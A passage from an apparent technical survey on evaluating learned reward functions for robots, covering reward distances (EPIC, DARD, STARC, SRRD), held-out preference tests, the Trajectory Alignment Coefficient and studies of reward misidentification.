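C(w·φ) = w₁C(φ₁) + … + wₖC(φₖ).

A researcher can canonicalise each feature once and then look for the weighted sum that correlates best with the canonical true reward. Ordinary least-squares regression, with a constant term, finds it. If the regression explains a share r² of the variance in the canonical true reward, no weights on these features can get closer than

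D_min = √((1 − r)/2).

D_min is the loss that remains with the best weights, expressed as a distance. It ranges from 0, when the features can express the true reward up to scale and shaping, to about 0.71, when they carry no linear information about it. If a recovered reward's distance exceeds D_min, the excess comes from the weights. Even a regression that explains 96% of the variance corresponds to a D_min of 0.1. In the numerical example, the features would have to explain more than 99.9% of the variance to bring the regret bound under 20.

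The calculation also identifies redundant features. Suppose a designer includes progress towards a goal, computed as the old distance to the goal minus γ times the new distance. This is pure potential shaping, so its canonical value is zero everywhere. The feature may speed up learning, but it can't change how the reward ranks policies.

D_min is easy to compute for the mug with a simpler measure, the correlation of path returns. This measure applies the same formula √((1 − ρ)/2) to whole returns instead of canonical rewards. Gleave and colleagues used it as a baseline for EPIC. Shaping doesn't affect it if all paths share the same start and end points, because shaping then adds the same constant to every undiscounted return. We assume this holds for the four mug paths.

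In the training layout, length explains only 5.7% of the variance in the true returns, so r is about 0.24 and the distance for {length} is at least 0.62. The reward −(length) − 10(right side) has a distance of 0 in this layout. After the laptop moves, this reward's returns have a correlation of −0.87 with the true returns, and the distance rises to 0.97.

| Feature set | Smallest distance, training | Smallest distance, deployment | Smallest distance, both layouts together | Distance of the earlier recovered reward, both together |
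|---|---|---|---|---|
| {length} | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| {length, right side} | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| {length, steps over laptop} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The set {length, right side} reaches 0 in each layout separately, with a penalty on the right side in one and a bonus in the other. When the regression fits all eight returns at once, the best weight on the spurious right-side feature is zero. Path a is optimal under the resulting reward in both layouts, and it is also the choice with the lowest average regret.

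A designer can find what the features are missing by comparing the paths whose return this regression overestimates with those whose return it underestimates. With the weights that fit both layouts best, the predicted return is 5 too high for every path that crosses the laptop and 5 too low for every other path.

Comparing path returns can be seriously misleading when episodes start in different places. If both rewards have a very large potential at one starting state, their returns depend almost entirely on where the robot began, so even unrelated rewards look identical. Potentials of opposite sign make otherwise identical rewards look like opposites. On the line task, where the starting position varied, this measure put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart.

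The correlation of returns can still reveal similarities that EPIC misses. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, EPIC placed running and backflipping rewards about 0.71 apart regardless of direction, but their returns were more correlated when both rewards favoured movement in the same direction.

### Rewards for impossible moves

When EPIC averages rewards, it draws the next state independently of the current one, so many of the transitions are physically impossible, such as a household robot jumping across a room in one step. Hand-written rewards may give sensible values for these transitions, but a neural network's training data contains nothing like them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that the network's arbitrary values can distort the comparison.

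Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw plausible next states:

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S', A, S″)].

Here S' is a state that the model predicts after s, and S″ is one that it predicts after s'. The potentials still cancel, and the Pearson step is unchanged. The last term can still pair two states that don't follow one another, but they are close together, so the reward network's output is less likely to be wildly inaccurate.

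Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a navigation task with moving balls and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. One reward they tested matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and returned random noise on impossible ones. The robot could never make the impossible moves, so the noise didn't affect it, and policies trained on this reward did well. DARD gave a distance of 0 from the true reward, while EPIC gave 0.64 on navigation and 0.53 on Reacher.

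The learned rewards were trained either on numerical labels or on preferences between trajectories. The table lists both the distances computed from a random policy's transitions and the true returns of policies trained on each reward, averaged over five runs.

| Task and training data | EPIC | DARD | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Navigation, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
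| Reacher, labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

On Reacher, EPIC ranks the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly, but an engineer comparing its values of 0.050 and 0.064 would hardly expect one policy to earn less than half as much as the other. The engineer couldn't choose a safe threshold from these numbers without further calibration.

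A variation on the navigation experiment supports Wulfe and colleagues' explanation of why EPIC failed. When they trained the label-based reward on randomly paired states like those EPIC uses, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014, while the policy's return stayed at about 12. The size of the original failure is less informative, because they included the squared distance between successive states in the reward network's inputs to make the problem visible.

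DARD needs a transition model, though a learned one worked almost as well as the true one on these small tasks. It also assumes that the dynamics won't change much after deployment. Short time steps and smooth rewards are a bigger problem for robots, because every available action can then lead to nearly the same reward, leaving DARD to compare mostly small errors in the reward network. This often happens with rewards based on the distance to a goal, which is why DARD did poorly on the maze task.

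### Bounds in both directions

Impossible moves can also make the EPIC distance misleading. Suppose two rewards agree on large values for moves the robot can't make and disagree on small values for moves it can. If the coverage distribution includes both kinds, the agreement dominates the correlation and the EPIC distance can be tiny. A robot that optimizes one reward may still do almost as badly as possible under the other.

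Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, therefore measure regret against the gap between the best and worst true returns instead of the norm of the reward. They call a distance d "sound" if there is a constant U such that, whenever the recovered reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U(max J − min J)d.

J is the true return. This covers any step from one policy to another that the recovered reward favours, including incomplete optimisation. A distance d is "complete" if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some such step has a regret of at least L(max J − min J)d. A small distance is then both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

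Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither property. The norm of a reward can be arbitrarily large compared with the range of returns, so EPIC's upper bound on regret does not limit regret as a share of that range. Two rewards can also have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies in exactly the same order. The original theorem still holds, and Skalse and colleagues extend it from optimal policies to any two policies, but it gives too little information about the share of achievable reward that could be lost.

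Their own distances, the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) family, satisfy both conditions for finite states and actions. Like DARD, they depend on the dynamics. Besides shaping, they remove differences that leave each action's expected reward unchanged, since these can't affect behaviour. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both states has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return.

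One STARC canonicalisation, called Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' follows the environment's dynamics and V(s) is the expected future reward from state s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The researcher divides each canonical reward by its norm and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

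The constants U and L exist for each environment, but an engineer can't tell from the theorem alone whether a distance of 0.1 is safe. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues therefore also computed distances and regret for 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL with the same Euclidean norm. Replacing that norm with the sum of absolute values raised VAL's correlation to 0.873.

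Based on squared correlations, VAL accounts for about 73% of the variation in regret and EPIC for about 61%. The choice of norm and distance can matter more than the choice of canonicalisation. With a different norm and distance, EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation with regret of only 0.052. The experiment used small random environments and no rewards learned from people, so these correlations may not carry over to robot tasks.

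Estimating the distance in a continuous environment is harder still. On Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others and estimated distances of 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, but the distance for the shaped reward should have been 0. They attribute the inflation to sampling noise, which the calculation turns into positive differences. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards but can't show that the best candidate is good enough.

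Every canonicalisation in the STARC family is linear, so for linear rewards a researcher can again canonicalise the features separately and find the best weights by regression, this time without a constant term if the distance uses the Euclidean norm. The value function V of each feature is the expected future total of that feature under the fixed policy. Ten features therefore need ten value functions, however many weightings the researcher tests.

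### Distances from sparse data

Recorded data contain only a small part of the transitions these formulas need. In a ten-by-ten grid, a robot that can move only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 different transitions, while the formulas use at least 10,000 pairings of cells. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies the case where a researcher has reward values only for the transitions in a sample. EPIC's averages then leave out some transitions, so the potentials no longer cancel.

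An example with eight states, one action and random potentials shows how missing transitions affect canonicalisation. The versions of the reward differ only by shaping, so canonicalisation should give a transition the same value under each version. It did when every transition was present. With about a third of the transitions missing, the canonical value of one transition had a standard deviation of 2.84 across 1,000 simulations. With 77% missing, the standard deviation was 7.36.

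Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages over states that follow one another in the data wherever possible. Let S₁ be the states that follow s', S₂ those that follow s, S₃ all the states in which recorded transitions start, and S₄ all the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ follow S₁ and S₂. Writing R(X, Y) for the average reward between two groups, the canonical reward is

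R(s, a, s') + γR(s', S₁) − R(s, S₂) − γR(S₃, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, S₅) − γR(S₂, S₆) + γR(S₃, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, S₅).

With full information, the potentials of all six groups cancel. Only the last two terms pair groups that needn't follow one another, and the data usually contain at least some of those pairs. The last step is again to compute a Pearson distance.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also derive worst-case limits on the shaping that remains when data are missing. SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes almost no transitions between consecutive groups are missing. It also divides the remaining shaping by the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has twice as many terms as EPIC, so part of its advantage comes from this division.

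The main test used two equivalent rewards that differed only by shaping, on 20-by-20 versions of a grid world and the navigation task. Sample sizes ranged from 1 to 2,000 rollouts, and results were averaged over 200 trials. SRRD approached the correct distance of 0 with less data than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent states, the sample always covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did little better than a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

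This test compared only equivalent rewards, so a measure that rated every pair as identical would have scored perfectly. A second experiment checks whether SRRD can also tell different rewards apart. A classifier used the nearest labelled rewards to predict which agent each unlabelled reward came from. Across seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and more accurate than DARD in 24. On Robomimic, a dataset of robot manipulation, the accuracy for rewards from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning was 89.8% with SRRD, 86.8% with EPIC and 79.5% with DARD.

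Recognising an agent by its reward is a different task from predicting regret. Two agents with clearly different rewards can both carry the mug safely, while a small difference in how the reward treats the laptop can lead an agent to ruin the keyboard. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that regret approaches zero as the SRRD distance does, but their experiments don't measure how well the distance predicts regret.

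### What each distance requires

The choice of distance depends largely on which information is available.

| Distance | Data and models needed | Proven bound on regret | Main practical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of path returns | Complete trajectories, preferably with fixed start and end states | None | Shaping distorts it when starts vary |
| EPIC | Broad sample of transitions; reward values for arbitrary pairs of states | Upper, relative to the reward's norm | Learned rewards are unreliable on impossible moves |
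| DARD | Sample of transitions and a transition model | None | Small differences between nearby moves are lost in noise |
| STARC with VAL | Sampled dynamics and value functions for a fixed policy | Upper and lower, relative to the range of returns | Estimates in continuous tasks are noisy |
| SRRD | Recorded transitions with reward values | Upper | Its link to regret lacks an experimental test |

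Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating STARC's value functions takes much of the computation that a direct comparison was supposed to save. This objection is fair when comparing many unrelated neural rewards, but weaker for weighted sums of the same features, because each feature needs only one value function.

DARD is also less independent of impossible moves than its design suggests. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, the robot cycles through three states in a fixed order, whatever it does. Two rewards are zero on every possible move and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy gets zero reward under both, but their DARD distance is positive because the last term of its formula can still pair states that never follow one another.

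All five distances also need values of the true reward or a trusted proxy. In a simulator, these values are available for any transition. For a robot carrying coffee in someone's home, usually nobody can supply them, but the person can still say which of two trajectories they prefer.

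## What does success at predicting held-out preferences show?

A researcher can hold out some of a person's answers, fit the reward to the rest, and check how well the fitted reward predicts the held-out answers. This test needs neither a true reward nor a trained policy, so it works for a real robot in someone's home. But the score depends heavily on which answers the researcher holds out, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the robot will behave well.

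### Accuracy, log-likelihood and rank correlation

The simplest score is held-out preference accuracy, the share of unseen trajectory pairs that the recovered reward ranks the same way the person did. Random guessing scores about 50%. A second score, the average log-likelihood, also accounts for how confident each prediction was. It is the average natural log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the person's actual answer. It is 0 if those probabilities are all 1, −0.69 if they are all 0.5, and far lower if they are close to 0.

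In the training layout, the reward −(length) − 10(right side) orders all six pairs of paths correctly, with an average log-likelihood of −0.03. When the laptop moves, the same reward orders only two of the six pairs correctly, and the average log-likelihood falls to −5.70. The model still assigns a probability above 99.9% to the person choosing path b over path a. Doubling every weight would push the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1 and lower the log-likelihood further, but wouldn't change the accuracy.

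Kendall's tau is a rank correlation between two orderings: the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1 and, without ties, equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The table compares only paths within the same layout, so each layout gives six pairs.

| Recovered reward | Correct pairs, training | Correct pairs, deployment | Kendall's tau, both layouts | Average regret |
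|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06(length) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | −0.33 | 8 |
| −(length) | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 4 |
| −(length) − 10(right side) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 6 |
| −(length) − 1.5(steps over laptop) | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.83 | 0 |
| −(length) − 5(steps over laptop) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone choosing between the third and fourth rewards by training accuracy would pick the third, which makes the robot move the mug over the laptop in deployment. The fourth reward's only mistake is ranking path a above path c in training, where neither is the best path.

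### Which answers to keep back

Holding out a random fifth of the preference pairs as a test set leaks information, because the same trajectory appears in many pairs. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) took people's ratings of simulated robot videos and turned each person's ratings into pairs. On the Reacher arm task, one person's 159 ratings became 10,103 pairs, so each trajectory appears in about 127 of them. After a random split, a typical trajectory in the test set would also appear in about 100 training pairs. A lookup table with one score per trajectory and no features would then predict most of the test answers, because if the training answers put A above B and B above C, the table already ranks A above C.

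Splitting by trajectory prevents this leak. The researcher could reserve 32 of the 159 trajectories, fit the reward to pairs among the other 127, and test it on pairs among the 32. This leaves out pairs that mix the two groups, about a third of the total. Near-duplicates, such as two clips from one recording, should stay on the same side of the split. Error bars should also come from resampling trajectories rather than pairs, since 10,000 pairs built from 159 ratings contain much less information than 10,000 independent answers.

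But a split by trajectory wouldn't expose the right-side feature, because that feature predicts equally well for every path in the training layout. The test set has to include layouts with the laptop in places where the training set never puts it. The toy-box task of Hwang and colleagues would similarly need test pairs with the colours swapped.

If the robot will serve people who gave no training answers, the test should also hold out all the answers from some people. Muslimani and colleagues trained a separate reward on each person's ratings of Reacher trajectories. With the same learning method, the resulting policies' average returns ranged from −13 to −48, depending on the person. A reward can have a good average result across people and still work badly for some of them.

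Information about the test set can also leak through the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needed a simulated person to compare invented feature totals, but their true reward could score only real transitions. They therefore fitted a substitute reward that ranked 500 evaluation trajectories as the true reward did, and used it to label the invented pairs. Then they tested the recovered reward on the same 500 trajectories. Those scores measure how well the features can rank those trajectories more than how well the reward would do on new ones. The problem doesn't affect their results with a language model as the labeller.

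### How accurate can any reward be?

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. If a person picks the first trajectory of a pair with probability p, no fixed prediction can be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. The average of this larger value over all test pairs is the label-noise ceiling, and even the true reward can't be expected to exceed it. For a person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true mug reward, the ceiling on the six training pairs is 97%.

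Nobody knows p for a real person, but repeated labels give an estimate. The researcher shows the same pairs again later, with the sides swapped, and records the share a of answers that stay the same. If every pair is equally noisy, a = p² + (1 − p)², and the ceiling is

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If a person is asked about each pair twice and 82% of the answers stay the same, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 90% when all pairs are equally hard. The ceiling is lower when some pairs are harder than others, but never below 82%. It would be exactly 82% if the person were certain about 64% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. A reward that predicts 85% of the answers might therefore be at the ceiling or as much as five points below it. Asking about each pair more than twice narrows this range, because the researcher can see which pairs are hard.

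Repetition can also reduce the noise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked their language model about each pair three times and took the majority answer. If each answer were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. But a labeller that misunderstands the task the same way each time looks consistent. People who remember their first answer also look more reliable than they are.

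Repeating a question with different people measures how much they agree with each other, rather than each person's consistency. Two people may each be completely consistent and still disagree about how close a mug may come to a laptop. Their disagreement lowers the highest accuracy a single shared reward can reach, but it doesn't limit a separate reward for each person.

### Opposite answers to the same features

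When even the best reward on a feature set scores well below the label-noise ceiling, the features are the likely cause. With the feature set {length, right side}, each path has the same features in both layouts, so any reward on these features must order two paths the same way in training and deployment. But the person prefers b to a in training and a to b in deployment, so the reward gets exactly one of those two answers right. The same is true of a and c, b and d, and c and d. Only a–d and b–c have the same answer in both layouts, so a reward can get both answers right for those pairs. The best possible score is therefore 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 of 12, or 67%, while the noise ceiling is 97% for a person whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Collecting more answers about these paths or using a neural network on the same two features cannot close that gap.

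The contradiction has to persist when the comparison is repeated, because a careless answer can look like a contradiction. Suppose the person compares a and b ten times in each layout, and chooses b nine times in the training layout but only once in the deployment layout. If the layout made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.001. If the person instead chose b about half the time in both layouts, noise would be enough to explain the contradiction.

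A weighted sum can fail on weaker contradictions because its prediction for a pair of paths depends only on the difference between their features. In the training layout, the person prefers the longer path in three pairs and the shorter path in the other three, so any nonzero weight on {length} predicts exactly 3 of the 6 preferences correctly.

This failure doesn't prove that length carries too little information. The four paths have different lengths, so a nonlinear function of length could rank them in any order and score 6 of 6 in training. Opposite answers to comparisons with identical features are stronger evidence, because no function of those features can fit both answers.

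Because continuous measurements rarely match exactly, a researcher can look for pairs with nearly the same features and opposite answers, ask about them again, and watch the recordings for a difference that the features don't capture. Finding no such pairs doesn't show that the set is complete. For example, {length, right side} produces no contradictions in the training layout alone.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

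Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned rank correlation into a measure of how well a reward matches a person's preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is Kendall's tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the person's preferences and the reward, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that only the person considers equal. The person doesn't need to rank every pair.

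Their example is a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The reward would rank staying parked above the gamble only if the return for a crash were below −90. Comparing outcomes that involve no chance shows only that a person thinks a crash is worst, but asking about gambles can also show how bad they think it is.

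The treatment of ties can inflate a coarse reward's score. In the mug's training layout, a reward that only penalises the right side ranks four of the six pairs correctly and ties the other two, so its TAC is 4/√(6 × 4), or about 0.82. Breaking the ties at random would give an average of 0.67. The number of ties is therefore worth reporting next to the coefficient.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for infinite trajectories, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves TAC unchanged. Potential shaping also leaves it unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. With finite trajectories, the two trajectories in each pair should also end in the same state and have the same number of steps, because a constant added at every step favours longer trajectories.

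The number of trajectories matters too, since people can't rank thousands of them. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards for a small grid world on 1,200 trajectories and then on small subsets. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from the full set, and scores from 25 had an average of 0.93. But all the trajectories came from the same kind of partly trained agents, so the check measures sampling error and can't reveal behaviour those agents never produced.

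### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

In the 2025 user study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid world where an agent must find water before it can eat. Participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by the true score, which stood in for an expert's preferences. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw each TAC, and 95% with an added plot of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort.

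These were fairly easy choices. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. The study shows that TAC helps people avoid rewards that fail almost completely, but it doesn't test whether TAC helps them choose between two reasonable ones.

In the 2026 follow-up, which used a harder task, eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander to match the preferences of one expert, a member of the research team who had judged 148 pairs of videos. Everyone could see the returns that their weights gave to the trajectories in each pair, and six people also saw the TAC. Agents trained on these six people's final weights landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five people's weights (p = 0.042). The 20% average came entirely from one person's weights, which achieved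 99%, while the other four people's achieved 0%.

TAC tracked performance only loosely. All three rewards with a TAC below 0.5 failed in every run. Among the eight above 0.6, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The agent never landed on the pad with one reward that had a TAC of 0.68, but always did with another that had a TAC of 0.62. Across all 11 rewards, the correlation between TAC and success was about 0.60.

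The study assumes that the eight features are sufficient for the task, so it tests only whether TAC helps people find good weights. It does not test whether a low TAC would have led them to notice a missing feature.

### Training a reward on the coefficient

Tuning by hand took the participants more than 40 attempts on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also built a loss function that trains a reward to maximise TAC directly. TAC changes in jumps whenever a pair switches order, which makes it unsuitable for gradient descent. Their Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

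loss = 1 − average of y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how steep the curve is. The loss for one pair never exceeds 2, however wrong the prediction is. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels can change the weights a lot.

With a finite α, Soft-TAC gives almost no weight to answers that strongly contradict the current reward. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, random errors don't change which reward is best, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes that some available reward fits every error-free answer, which may not be true when a feature is missing. They also point out that the loss stops pushing the reward to fit answers that depend on context outside the features. This helps training but makes a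 missing feature harder to detect, because those answers would reveal it. A researcher who uses Soft-TAC should therefore inspect the pairs that the final reward gets wrong.

Soft-TAC's gains over cross-entropy varied by task. On Lunar Lander, the success rate was 70% with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). On Hopper, the two scored nearly the same, at 1,011 and 991, far below the 2,540 that policies trained on the true reward scored. The clearest gain was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the best laps averaged 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC and 277.7 with cross-entropy.

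### Ranking every trajectory or finding the best one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used TAC as their main measure instead of training policies on their recovered rewards, because training was resource-intensive in their three domains and finding a truly optimal policy was infeasible. They also argue that TAC measures alignment better when the evaluation trajectories are numerous and diverse, because it covers how a reward ranks all of them, while a policy's performance depends only on those the reward ranks near the top.

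That argument holds if the aim is to describe a person's preferences in full. It is weaker if the aim is to predict what a robot will do, because an optimiser searches for the highest-ranked trajectory. With 500 trajectories, the number they used, there are 124,750 pairs. If a reward orders 499 trajectories perfectly but puts the worst one first, only 499 pairs are wrong and TAC is 0.992, yet a robot choosing among these trajectories would pick the worst. If a reward instead puts the best trajectory first and reverses the order of all the others, TAC is −0.992, but the robot would pick the best.

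Real rewards are rarely this extreme, but the follow-up study contains milder cases. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's default reward landed on the pad every time, even though that reward had a TAC of only 0.62 on the expert's answers. The learned rewards had higher TACs, between 0.80 and 0.88, but lower average success rates. The paper describes no held-out set for these scores, so they may partly reflect overfitting. The expert also judged pairs in which both landers failed, and preferred a quick crash to one after a long hover. Ranking such pairs correctly raises TAC but does little to help an agent land.

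In the racing game, the Soft-TAC and cross-entropy rewards for fast driving had almost the same TAC, 0.97 and 0.965. But the best laps of agents trained on them differed by seven seconds on average, and the cross-entropy agents failed to finish with 11 of 552 cars, compared with about one for Soft-TAC. The rewards for timid driving had negative TACs, around −0.27 with Soft-TAC, but agents trained on them collided far less often than agents trained on the default reward, 1.0 times against 4.4. For this comparison, Muslimani and colleagues selected the most timid policies from each training run. They did this for every reward, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

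The choice of trajectories also limits the test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took theirs from successive stages of training on the true reward. Like any set of recordings, this sample may lack the strange behaviour that a faulty reward would produce. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including trajectories from agents trained on different rewards, which makes such behaviour more likely to appear. A researcher can also report accuracy separately for pairs that include one of the person's favourite trajectories, and for pairs that include one of the trajectories the recovered reward scores highest. In the example with 500 trajectories, the recovered reward gives the worst trajectory the highest score, so it ranks every pair containing that trajectory incorrectly.

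## Why can a reward that predicts preferences well still make the robot fail?

A reward that passes a held-out test can still give poor results once an optimiser goes beyond the recorded behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They call it reward misidentification, where the learned reward has a low test error but a robot that optimises it performs poorly under the true reward.

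### High accuracy, low success

The main experiment covers three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on each task's true reward. They then degraded this policy by making the robot take a random action with probability 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 at each step. This gave 324 trajectories, which form 52,326 pairs, and they labeled each pair using the true reward.

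A neural network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these pairs. The test set contained all 1,770 pairs that can be formed from 60 other trajectories, so leakage between overlapping pairs can't explain the high scores. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

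| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | True return, trained on learned reward | True return, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

A weak optimiser could also cause low success rates, so Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the expert, as in Ng's Optimization Verification test. The trained policy scored 45.0 against the expert's 3.4 in Reacher, 277 against 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 against 10.3 in Itch Scratching. The learned reward was therefore at fault, because it ranked the failing policy above the successful one. One human comparison of the two could have revealed this mistake, but the test set contained no trajectories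 from the failing policy.

More data of the same kind didn't reliably help. In Reacher, going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Success in Feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but in Itch Scratching it never got much above 1%.

### How a weak correlation becomes a large reward

Reacher's true reward penalises only the distance between fingertip and target and the size of the motor commands. The network's inputs also included the joints' angular velocities, which had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the training data. The learned reward therefore rose slightly with speed, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin it very fast. On the test data, the learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it gave a folded arm that was also spinning a much higher score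 than either.

For example, suppose the learned reward at each moment is −(distance in metres) + 0.01(speed in radians per second), and no speed in the training data exceeds 5. In that data, the speed term adds at most 0.05, so it can reverse a comparison between two moments only if their distances differ by less than 5 cm. But an arm spinning at 50 radians per second while 20 cm from the target scores −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which is higher than the score of 0 for an arm resting on the target.

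More generally, let p be the probability of a transition in the training data and q its probability under the optimised policy. If q is never more than K times p, then

average error under q ≤ K × (average error under p),

where the error is the absolute difference between the learned and true rewards. If fast spinning makes up 1% of the training data and 90% of the robot's eventual behaviour, K is at least 90, so an average error of 0.02 in training could become 1.8 after optimisation. Preference accuracy gives even less protection, because it counts how many pairs are in the wrong order and ignores how large the errors in the reward are.

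In Feeding, the error came from a relevant feature in the wrong form. The network received the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, while the true reward depends on the distance between them. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth, even though the distance was growing again. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. The network could have learned the right form, but the training data included few examples from the far side of the mouth.

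The reward for Itch Scratching had a similar flaw involving a signed difference. It also weighted the motor commands for two of the arm's joints too heavily. The robot swung the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch without scratching it.

### Repairs that work for one fault and not another

Tien and colleagues define distractors as inputs that the true reward doesn't use. In Reacher, these include joint angles and angular velocities. Removing all of them improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly as more were left in. Removing distractors did little for Feeding, because the feature that caused the trouble there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does depend on.

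In a test of a missing feature, hiding the information about the food from the reward network in Feeding cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food. The food features were therefore necessary for learning the reward but not for performing the task. A designer who chooses reward features based only on what the robot needs to sense may leave out some that the reward needs.

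The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, probably because the reward network was larger. Feeding with the largest dataset was the only case where enlarging the network steadily improved the policy.

Itch Scratching shows that a feature can be hard to learn even when the network has all the information needed to compute it. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough from its previous point of contact, and doesn't press too hard. Learning still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single feature, "scratched", that indicates whether the robot has performed the motion successfully.

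They also simulated labellers who make mistakes. One kind followed the Bradley-Terry model and mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs. With these labels, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policy was far worse. Across these experiments, a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy could lead to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that was trained on less data.

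### The same reward at two distances

Comparing the learned reward directly with the true reward might reveal these faults even if accuracy doesn't. Tien and colleagues computed EPIC distances, which ignore scale and potential shaping, on both the transitions used to learn the reward and those the robot produced while optimising it. The table shows two comparisons on Feeding, one about missing features and one about label noise.

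| Recovered reward | Distance from true reward, reward-learning data | Distance from true reward, optimisation data |
|---|---|---|
| Food features hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| All features present | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
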